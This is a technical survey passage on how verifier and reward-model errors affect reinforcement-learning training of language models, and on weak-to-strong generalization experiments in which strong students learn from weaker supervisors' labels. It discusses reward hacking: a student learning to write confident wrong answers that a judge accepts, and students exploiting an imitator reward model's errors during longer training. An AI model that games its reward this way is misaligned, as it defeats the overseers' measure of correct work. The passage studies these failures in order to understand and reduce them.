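The actual delay also depends on $\sigma$, which varies with the kind of error the verifier makes. Suppose a student is right 10% of the time and two verifiers each have a $J$ of 0.3. The first accepts 30% of right answers and no wrong ones, so $J/\sigma$ is about 1.76. The second accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones, so $J/\sigma$ is about 0.68. The first verifier pushes the student 2.6 times as hard, because false positives add a lot of variation to the marks when most answers are wrong.

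Late in training the order reverses. The student's remaining error falls as $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only as $1/t$ if it sometimes does. With such rejections, cutting the error to a tenth means multiplying the training time by ten rather than by about three.

These formulas describe the average push over unlimited samples. With a finite group of $G$ answers, the actual push fluctuates around that average by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{G}$. When $J$ is close to zero, these fluctuations can easily be larger than the average push.

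### Accuracy is the wrong measure of a verifier

A verifier's accuracy is the share of its marks that are correct, and it can be high even when $J$ is zero or negative. Suppose 90% of a student's answers are wrong. A verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its $J$ is zero and the student can't learn from it. A verifier that accepts 2% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones is 88% accurate, but its $J$ is −0.02 and training would make the student worse. A verifier that accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones is 71% accurate, but its $J$ is 0.5 and the student improves.

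A verifier's accuracy also depends on how often the student is right. The verifier that rejects everything would be only 10% accurate for a student that is right 90% of the time, although its behavior would still be the same.

### Answers the student never writes

The growth formula gives zero when $c$ is zero, so even a perfect verifier can't help a student that never writes a right answer. Learning is also slow when $c$ is near zero. With a perfect verifier, a student that is right 1% of the time improves about 127 times more slowly than one that is right half the time.

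If a student is right once in a thousand tries, only about one in 125 groups of eight answers contains a right one. In the other groups, a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers accepts at least one 83% of the time, and the update then favours a wrong answer. These mistaken updates cancel out on average if the errors are random, but they add noise to the rare useful updates.

Training can also reduce the variety of ways the student reaches a right answer. Rad and colleagues extended their analysis to questions with several right approaches and found that, if $J$ is positive, the approach that starts out most common eventually replaces the rest. An approach's share of the right answers grows only while it exceeds the sum of the squared shares of all the right approaches. If three approaches have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 38%, so only the first grows. This can happen even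 if the verifier accepts all three equally often, because the student uses the first most often and training therefore reinforces it most.

### When a penalty ties the student to its starting point

Training usually penalizes the student for drifting from its starting model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with this penalty and random reward errors, the student still improves on its starting accuracy when $J$ is positive, but settles at a strictly lower level than it would with correct rewards, however long training lasts.

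The effect is easiest to calculate in a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In that variant, a student that best balances reward against the penalty has $e^{J/\beta}$ times its original odds of giving a right answer, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the student starts at 10% accuracy and $\beta$ is 0.2, training with a perfect verifier ($J = 1$) raises its accuracy to 94%, while training with a verifier whose $J$ is 0.5 raises it to only 58%.

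*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that this does not contradict Rad and colleagues, whose claim about the end point holds when there is no penalty. Rad and colleagues themselves found that a penalty makes the end point depend on $J$.

In this example, halving the penalty would bring the student back to 94%. El Mansouri and colleagues instead estimate the verifier's two error rates and correct the training signal for them. Both remedies assume that the errors are random.

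### Errors the student can learn to trigger

Suppose a judge model accepts a random 90% of right answers, rejects every clumsy wrong answer, and accepts every wrong answer that sounds confident. At the start, 50% of the student's answers are right, 45% are clumsy and wrong, and 5% are confident and wrong. The judge therefore accepts 10% of wrong answers, so $J$ is 0.8 and training looks safe.

But a confident wrong answer always earns 1, while a right answer earns 0.9 on average. The table shows the best trade-off between reward and penalty as the penalty gets weaker (as $1/\beta$ gets larger).

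| $1/\beta$ | Right answers | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 79% | 45% | 0.45 |
| 4.4 | 85% | 90% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 79% | 100% | −0.10 |
| 40 | 15% | 100% | −0.10 |

The way the judge treats each kind of answer does not change. $J$ changes because the student stops writing clumsy answers, so almost all its remaining wrong answers are ones the judge accepts. Accuracy peaks where $J$ reaches zero. Weakening the penalty further would help if the judge's errors were random, but here it makes the student worse.

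Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may change as the student does, so $J$ gives only the current direction of learning. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports training runs in which patterned errors led to all three outcomes in its title, and neither $J$ nor the overall error rate predicted well which would occur. Gupta and Joshi consider the largest gap in the field to be the lack of a theory for errors that a student can exploit.

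Averaging $J$ over questions can hide a similar problem, because GRPO compares answers to one question at a time. Suppose the answer key is wrong for one question in ten, and a fifth of the student's wrong answers to those questions match the key. The verifier then accepts no right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.2 on those questions. If $J$ is 1 on the rest, the average is 0.88, but the student still learns the wrong answer to every question with a faulty key.

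### Rewards that are too close together

A reward model usually scores each answer on a continuous scale. Benchmarks measure its accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this distance also matters.

Suppose a student usually writes one of three equally likely answers, whose true values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them perfectly, but the best answer earns only 0.02 more than the worst, so the training signal is weak. Multiplying all the scores by a constant may not be possible, because the reward model may use the rest of its range for answers that this student almost never writes.

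Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the variance $V$ of the rewards for the student's initial answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$. In the example, the variance of the reward model's scores is 1/900 that of the true values, so the theorem's minimum time is almost ten times as long. When likely answers earn similar rewards, the slope that training follows is nearly flat, and the proof shows it can't steepen quickly either.

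High reward variance is not enough for a student to learn. Marking answers by coin flip gives the highest possible variance for rewards of 0 and 1, but the student learns nothing from it.

Razin and colleagues also proved two results about a simplified student with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. First, any such student learns arbitrarily slowly from some perfectly accurate reward model, but quickly from another that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate one gives a much higher reward to a single good answer that the student sometimes writes, and its mistakes about all the other answers have little effect. Second, the better of two reward models for one student can be the worse one for another, even if both students start with the same average true reward. This is possible because a reward model that singles out one good answer is useless to a student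 that almost never writes it.

The experiments tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a high-quality reward model in place of human judgement as the ground truth. Five other reward models were trained to imitate it, with varying numbers of the training comparisons coming from the student's own answers. A sixth reward model kept the ground truth's ranking but moved the scores closer together. All rewards were on the same overall scale.

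The five imitators ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the student's answers correctly, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The sixth model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, and training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. Training on the ground truth, with a variance of 0.26, was also slower than training on an imitator for the first couple of epochs (passes through the training questions).

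After one epoch, the student's gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance and 0.94 with an average of its variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to have low variance. The less accurate models' advantage was also temporary. With longer training on an imitator, true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, as the student began to exploit the imitator's errors.

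In a second experiment, high variance again did not make up for a poor reward model. Among four publicly available reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every student. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own reward, but these gains did not carry over to the true reward.

The theorem covers methods that maximise the average reward directly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the differences between them, so it should be less affected by this problem. But Razin and colleagues report that the theorem's implications also hold in experiments with GRPO.

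### A limit on repeated sampling

Some methods use a verifier to choose among a model's answers without training the model. The model can keep answering until the verifier accepts, or write a fixed number of answers and submit the one with the highest score. The second method depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best verifier for it.

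If a model is right with probability $c$, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{ca}{ca + (1-c)b}.$$

If a model is right 10% of the time, and the earlier verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, only 34.5% of accepted answers are right. Letting the model try again after each rejection makes it more likely that an answer is eventually accepted, but doesn't change this percentage.

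Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak model can't match a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if the strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers are. They tested this on programming tasks, with the usual tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the ground truth. Weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

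A verifier that gives scores can be made stricter by raising the score it requires, which usually lowers both $a$ and $b$. Plotting $a$ against $b$ for every possible threshold gives the verifier's error curve, also known as its ROC curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that both methods of repeated sampling approach the same limit as the number of answers grows. If the curve starts at zero, the limit is

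$$\frac{cs}{cs + (1-c)},$$

where $s$ is the slope of the curve at its start, or roughly the ratio of $a$ to $b$ at the strictest thresholds. For a model that is right 10% of the time, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 50%, and reaching 90% takes a slope of 81. If some threshold lets through right answers and no wrong ones, the limit is 100%.

$J$ is therefore a poor guide to repeated sampling. A verifier that accepts 30% of right answers and no wrong ones has a $J$ of only 0.3, but every answer it accepts is right, though the model needs about 33 attempts on average to get one accepted.

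Results from a few samples don't reveal the limit either, because they depend on a different part of the curve. Dorner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, the same early results are compatible with a limit of 0% or 100%. On one school mathematics problem, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy when a small model chose among up to three answers, but their accuracies diverged as the number of answers grew.

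The limit may also apply to reinforcement learning. Dorner and colleagues showed that if a fixed rule decides which answers to accept, then as the penalty for drifting from the starting model shrinks to zero, the ideal trained student behaves like a model that samples until the rule accepts an answer. A student that starts at 10% accuracy would reach 34.5% with a rule that accepts 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the errors occurred at the same rates but were drawn at random for each answer, the student would reach 100% under Rad and colleagues' analysis. $J$ starts at 0.75 in both cases. With random errors, every wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.2, so training favors the right answers, which average 0.95. A fixed rule gives some wrong answers a reward of 1 every time, which is the most a right answer can receive.

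## Experiments: strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

Nobody can calculate in advance how many of a small language model's errors a larger model will copy. Burns and colleagues measured this with a family of models ranging from about GPT-2's level to GPT-4. The models had the same general design and pretraining data, but the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. None had been fine-tuned before the experiments.

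### Three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues carried out their three training runs (for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling) on three kinds of task.

The first was a set of 22 public language datasets covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Each dataset became a set of yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores about 50%. The supervisor learned from half of each dataset and gave soft labels to the other half.

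The second was chess puzzles, where the model reads the moves of a game so far and writes the best next move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 solved puzzles, and the student learned from the supervisor's answers to another 50,000.

The third was reward modelling, using comparisons of chat replies that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Burns and colleagues measured only how often the model correctly predicted which reply people preferred. They did not train an assistant with the resulting rewards, so the experiment does not show how well these reward models would work for training one.

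| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR of plain fine-tuning | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls | PGR stays level or rises |

A larger supervisor raised PGR on both the language tasks and chess. Increasing the student's size had a less consistent effect. On the language tasks, the gap grew with student size, and larger students also closed a larger share of it. In chess, the student's accuracy levelled off as its size grew, so it did not show most of the extra ability that training on ground truth would have brought out.

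Some chess students scored lower than the same model had before any fine-tuning. PGR compares the student with its supervisor, not with its own starting point, so a capable model can lose accuracy by training on weak labels and still have a positive PGR.

### Why reward modelling came last

Burns and colleagues list the poor results on reward modelling among their open questions, but one of their experiments suggests a partial explanation. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to write all the replies in the comparison data, without showing it which ones people had preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the best moment, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4, close to the results on the other tasks.

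The extra training contained no preference labels, so it probably helped by making it easier for the student to detect differences between replies. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, and training on them may have taught the student something about what a good reply looks like.

The strong models' ability at the language tasks may also have been unusually easy to elicit. Their pretraining text almost certainly included simple science questions like those in one of the datasets, but presumably contained fewer judgements about which of two chatbot replies is better.

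### How much of the error students copied

On yes-or-no questions, a student beats its supervisor if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Suppose the supervisor is right on a fraction $a$ of questions, and the student agrees with a fraction $p$ of the right labels and a fraction $q$ of the wrong ones. The student's accuracy is then

$$ap + (1-a)(1-q).$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student agrees with 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. In every 100 answers, the student corrects 12 of the supervisor's mistakes and gets 3.5 wrong that the supervisor got right, so it scores 78.5%. It outscores the supervisor by 8.5 points even though it copies most of the supervisor's mistakes.

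The student in this example agrees with its supervisor 84.5% of the time. A student that was always right would agree only 70% of the time, which is the supervisor's accuracy, so agreement above that level is a sign of copied mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement exceeded the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task, often by a noticeable margin.

Larger students copied fewer of the weak supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This surprised Burns and colleagues, since a larger model has more capacity to imitate and training rewarded imitation. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when labels are limited.

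Students copied more of their supervisor's errors as training went on. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any label twice, so it was learning the pattern behind the errors rather than memorising individual ones, as expected from the theory of early stopping.

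To measure the harm from training too long, Burns and colleagues found the point in training at which the student's accuracy on ground truth was highest. Stopping there raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. A developer without ground truth could instead stop when the student best matches the weak labels on held-out questions. On the language tasks, this gave a PGR about 0.10 lower than the best stopping point did, so it achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

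### Equal accuracy, different errors

In a smaller experiment, Burns and colleagues controlled which errors the student could represent. They took the features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions and trained only a final layer on top of them. The student could use all of the features and the supervisor only some, so the student could reproduce anything the supervisor did.

Students in this setting hardly improved on their supervisors. Burns and colleagues then made new labels by flipping correct answers at random until the error rate matched the supervisor's, and students trained on these were far more accurate than the labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, so it had learned the supervisor's own errors but not the random ones.

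This classification result shows the same split as the theory of squared error, in which a student keeps the errors it can represent and drops the rest. It also suggests that students in the main experiments may have done well only because a small model's errors are hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues tested this by making imitation trivial, adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is incorrect." Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

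A weak supervisor can also limit its student by labeling only the questions it finds easy, even if every label is correct. To study this separately from label errors, Burns and colleagues trained chess models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. The models improved overall on test puzzles of all difficulties, but on the hardest they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy questions often did well, although harder training questions generally helped.

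### Replications with open models

OpenAI's models and reward data are not public, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments exactly. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with 8 billion. It tested them on the original 22 language datasets and a few more. On four datasets, all the models were almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was positive on the other 21.

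EleutherAI's standard recipe was fine-tuning with an added term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. The term made little difference at this scale. Students trained with it did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

EleutherAI tried other ways to increase the gain, but none helped consistently. One method had the trained student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Others dropped or relabelled questions on which a simple classifier, built on the student's internal features, disagreed with the supervisor. The group suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That would be hard to reconcile with the much larger gains Burns and colleagues got from the confidence term in their largest students, and EleutherAI cautions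 that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

A single student usually has to learn many skills at once. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained students on eight datasets together, including school mathematics, logical inference and fact-checking. Their models had 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and each supervised the next larger one. Students trained on all eight skills together did about as well as students trained on one skill each, and both kinds beat their supervisors on average.

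The skills were also largely independent. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the mathematics labels with worse ones from a smaller model, the student's scores on the other skills hardly changed. Removing the mathematics data altogether had little effect on them either. Good labels for one skill are therefore unlikely to make up for bad labels for another, at least when the skills are as different as these.

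Zhou and colleagues then sorted the answers by which of the two models was right. The students corrected more of their supervisors' answers than they spoiled, but in every pair the student got some questions wrong that the supervisor had answered correctly. As in EleutherAI's experiment, the researchers also trained a second copy of the student on the first student's answers, and here the second copy did worse than the first. Training on a mix of the two sets of labels worked better than training on the student's labels alone, but worse than training on the supervisor's alone.

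Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. Another possible reason, based on the theory of filtered error, is that the second copy is the same kind of model as the first, so it can easily represent the first copy's errors and filters out few of them. The labels also lack the right answers that the first copy dropped.

### Supervisors working on unfamiliar data

All the supervisors so far labelled the same kind of data they had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* gives the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of scanner and may misread images from another. To imitate this, the study trained AlexNet, an old image classifier, on one set of images and had it label another for a much stronger student. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs.

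| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wild animals, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

Without a shift, the student recovered about 60% of the gap. On the three shifted tasks, it recovered about 2% on average, and on the satellite images it did worse than its supervisor. The high ceilings show that the student could have learned all three tasks well from correct labels.

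The damage was smaller in other settings. When the supervisor labelled product reviews by people whose reviews it had not seen, PGR was 0.11 for one pair of language models and 0.30 for another, compared with 0.31 and 0.53 without the shift. The performance gaps were only two to four points wide, so these PGRs are imprecise. When supervisors trained on helpfulness comparisons labelled harmlessness comparisons, PGR was 0.22, almost the same as without the shift. In both settings, the student had more labels with the shift than without it, which may have hidden part of the harm.

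Twenty supervisors that differed only in their random starting weights also varied much more in accuracy on shifted data than on familiar data. The more accurate supervisors generally had better students. Li and Cai's warning that accuracy can be a poor guide to a teacher's value therefore mostly did not apply here, perhaps because supervisors that differ only in their starting weights make similar kinds of error.

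#### When the mix of cases changes

A shift can be as simple as a change in how often unusual cases occur. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. A model may learn to rely on this spurious correlation between animal and background, and then misclassify a cow in a desert. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) worked out what happens when the share of unusual cases is $l$ in the teacher's training data, $u$ in the student's and $t$ in the test data.

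Their model is a linear one with squared error, in which both models can represent the truth and the teacher's errors come from having too few, noisy labels. The result is simplest if the student's features have nothing in common with the teacher's way of representing backgrounds, and the student gets plenty of labels. Up to a common factor, the errors are

$$\text{teacher: } d + m(t-l)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + m(u-l)^2.$$

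$m$ measures how different the usual and unusual cases are in the teacher's features, and $d$, which is at least 2, is the number of those features that represent the background. Suppose $d = 2$, $m = 25$, $l = 0.4$ and $t = 0.5$. The teacher's error is then 2.25. If the student's data have the same mix as the teacher's, with $u = 0.4$, the student's error is 1. If only 10% of the student's cases are unusual, its error is 3.25, which is higher than the teacher's, however many labels it gets.

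This happens for the same reason that a straight line fitted to scattered points is most reliable near their center. The student can't see the teacher's background features, so it learns the teacher's answers averaged over its own images. That average is most accurate when the student's images have the same center as the teacher's.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with up to ten pairs of pretrained models, training only the final layer. When the teacher had learned from data with few or no unusual cases, students gained on all four datasets as long as their own data had the same mix. The gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced, even though balancing is a common remedy for spurious correlations. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, making the student's data more balanced helped.

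### Do supervisor and student make the same mistakes?

In Liu and colleagues' theory, students gain more when their features differ from the teacher's. Researchers often can't inspect a model's features, but they can compare models' answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap.

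Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a student on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 56% of questions and both wrong on 6%, so they agree on 62% by chance. If they actually agree on 81%, they have covered half the distance from chance agreement to full agreement, and their similarity is 0.5. In general,

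$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

A value of 0 means the mistakes overlap as much as chance would produce, and negative values mean they overlap less. With more than two options, two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The measure also uses the models' probabilities, so two models that are 51% and 49% sure of an answer count as nearly alike, even though they choose different options.

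Goel and colleagues paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) and trained the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. They measured the similarity between the two models before training the student, then compared it with the student's improvement over its starting accuracy. The correlation was −0.85, so students tended to improve more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's.

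Much of this link comes from differences in accuracy. A student that starts far behind a fine-tuned supervisor has more room to improve, and its answers also tend to differ more. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35 but remained statistically significant. Similarity therefore still helps predict how much a student will gain, but much less than it did before this adjustment. They also note that they have not shown causation. That would require making a model's errors less similar without changing its ability, and nobody has a reliable way to do this.

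The theory of filtered error predicts a result in this direction, because a student that relies on different features from its supervisor should make different mistakes and copy fewer of the supervisor's. But the measure compares the models' answers, not the features they rely on, and a student whose answers differ from its supervisor's before training can still learn the supervisor's errors. The theory also assumes that the student can represent the truth. If it can't, dissimilar errors may only mean that the student is wrong about other things.

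#### Where the supervisor knows something the student doesn't

The usual explanation for these gains is that weak labels elicit what the student already knows. Goel and colleagues suspected that students also learn things that only the supervisor knows. They compared each student with the copy trained on ground truth. On questions the supervisor got wrong and the copy got right, the students were right 71.9% of the time. The supervisor's wrong answers could not have taught them this, so it is evidence of elicitation. On questions the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge learned from the supervisor.

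The second figure probably overstates the transfer. Two training runs of the same model will differ on borderline questions, so a student could get some of them right without learning anything from its supervisor. A control comparing two runs trained on ground truth would show how many.

If supervisors pass on knowledge, the ceiling used in PGR, which is the accuracy of a copy of the student trained on ground truth, is too low. Averaged over all 180 runs, students improved from 75.1% accuracy to 82.5% after training. The supervisors averaged 79.2% and the ceiling was 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 0.46. Goel and colleagues propose a higher ceiling of 89.2%, which counts a question as solvable if either the supervisor or the copy trained on ground truth answers it correctly. To reach it, a student would have to give the correct answer on every question that only one of the two gets right,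 as well as on those they both get right.

More capable models may learn less from one another. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar models from different developers were within each group. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. Agreement between capable models is therefore weaker evidence that they are right, which is the problem Li and Cai raised about choosing teachers without correct labels.

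### Was the ability there before training?

A high PGR shows that a student did well after training on poor labels, but not where its ability came from. For the language tasks, the student probably had much of that ability before the training. On a sample of seven tasks, Burns and colleagues gave untuned models a prompt containing five questions with correct answers. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as fine-tuning on ground truth.

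Elicitation may be harder for abilities that no person has, since a model could not have seen them demonstrated in its pretraining text. Burns and colleagues see this as a reason their results may be too optimistic. Their image experiment with AlexNet partly addresses the concern, because the students beat their supervisor even though they had been pretrained on images without category labels.

Fine-tuning on weak labels can also make correct answers easier to read from the student's features, even where the student itself answers wrongly. On a group of language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the pretrained student's features, using ground truth, and it reached 72% accuracy. After they fine-tuned the student on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, noticeably more than the student's own answers scored. Fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth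 gave 82%.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the student's ability to beat its supervisor by repeating the experiment at different points in pretraining. The students were 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout pretraining. The supervisors were models of about 1 billion parameters from the same families, which labelled comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Students from early snapshots, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia's, failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones succeeded, and the gain then levelled off.

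Yao and colleagues conclude that language models need pretraining to make this kind of gain. Medvedev and colleagues had proved that a student can beat its teacher without pretraining, but in their networks the student's advantage came from its size and from stopping training early. The snapshot results could also have a simpler explanation. An early snapshot is a poor model in every respect, and it might have lost to the supervisor even after training on correct labels. In that case, the experiment would show that a student has to be strong before it can outperform a weak supervisor, but not that pretraining had already taught it the task.

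Yao and colleagues found that students did better when a linear classifier could extract the relevant concepts from their features before fine-tuning. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance between snapshots. But the students in this experiment were themselves linear classifiers on fixed features, so the two scores measure nearly the same thing.

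The design also depends on ground truth, which a developer would lack in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate. Because the gains vary so much across datasets, EleutherAI argues that a developer would have to check each case against something more reliable than the weak supervisor.

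## Experiments: methods that decide which weak labels to trust

Students trained on weak labels correct some of their supervisor's mistakes, but Burns and colleagues found that they copy many others. Several methods are meant to reduce this copying by using the student's own knowledge to override some of the labels.

When student and supervisor disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 38 questions, and the student is right on 24 of these. Replacing every label with the student's answer would raise the accuracy of the labels from 70% to 80%. If a method instead overruled the supervisor on only 19 of the disagreements, and the student was right on 17 of those, the labels would be 85% accurate, which is better than either model alone. This is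 difficult because the method has to find those 19 questions without the correct answers.

### Rewarding the student's confidence

Burns and colleagues changed the target that the student learns from. For a yes-or-no question, let $f_w$ be the supervisor's probability of "yes", $f$ the student's current probability, and $\hat f$ the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. Plain fine-tuning moves $f$ towards $f_w$. The auxiliary confidence loss moves it towards a mixture,

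$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat f,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts.

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, the target is 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.65, which lowers the student's confidence but doesn't change its answer. When $\alpha$ is 0.5 or higher, no weak label can by itself move the target across 0.5.

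The student therefore has to learn what the task is before its own answers are given much weight. Burns and colleagues started $\alpha$ at zero and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They also adjusted the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounded up, because about half the answers in their datasets were "yes". This balancing is practical only when a question has few possible answers.

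On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few settings their accuracy was higher than their rate of agreement with the supervisor. They also gained less from stopping training at the ideal moment, which improved PGR by about 0.05 when the gap between the models was large, compared with 0.15 with plain fine-tuning.

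The gains from the confidence loss depended on a large gap between the supervisor and the student. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. EleutherAI found no significant effect, which is consistent with its estimate that its pair of models falls in the range where Burns and colleagues saw little effect.

The confidence loss also gave little protection when the supervisor's errors were very easy to copy. When Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's verdict into each question, average PGR with the loss was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

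A more basic weakness is that the loss reinforces the student's confident mistakes as strongly as its confident right answers. If the student gives a true statement a 10% chance and the supervisor gives it 70%, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 produces a target of 0.35, which favors the student's wrong answer over the supervisor's correct label.

The confidence loss can leave the student worse than its supervisor. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) found this in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the supervisor at 64.9% accuracy, a student with 14 billion parameters reached 65.9% after plain fine-tuning but only 62.2% with the confidence loss. With a better supervisor, at 78.9%, the loss raised the student's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%. One possible explanation is that GPT-2's labels taught the student so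 many wrong answers early in training that the loss then mostly reinforced errors.

### Overruling labels only where the student probably knows

Lang and colleagues wanted a better guide than the student's confidence in its answer. They had the student answer science questions from ARC, a dataset with known answers, and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained the student to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They call this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

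On a new task with only weak labels, the student's own answer replaces the weak label wherever P(IK) exceeds 0.8. Elsewhere, the new label is 90% of the weak label plus 10% of a weighted average of the labels in the batch, in which questions with similar internal features count most. This smoothing can reverse a label only if the supervisor's probability was between about 44% and 56%.

The table shows PGR for the same 14-billion-parameter student under two supervisors. SciQ contains science questions, and CosmosQA tests commonsense reasoning about short stories.

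| Supervisor | Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Plain fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 | Selective training | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion parameters | Plain fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion parameters | Confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion parameters | Selective training | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

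Selective training came first in every column, though the differences in accuracy are smaller than the differences in PGR. On SciQ with the Qwen supervisor, it raised the student's accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6%.

Part of the gain probably comes from the ARC labels, since the other methods had no correct labels beyond those used to train the supervisor. As a control, Lang and colleagues trained a student on ARC alongside the weak labels but did not use P(IK) to choose between labels. With the Qwen supervisor, the control's PGR was 0.64 on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA. The control achieved about three quarters of selective training's gain over plain fine-tuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA. Choosing labels helped on all three datasets, but it accounts for less than half of the improvement on SciQ and BoolQ.

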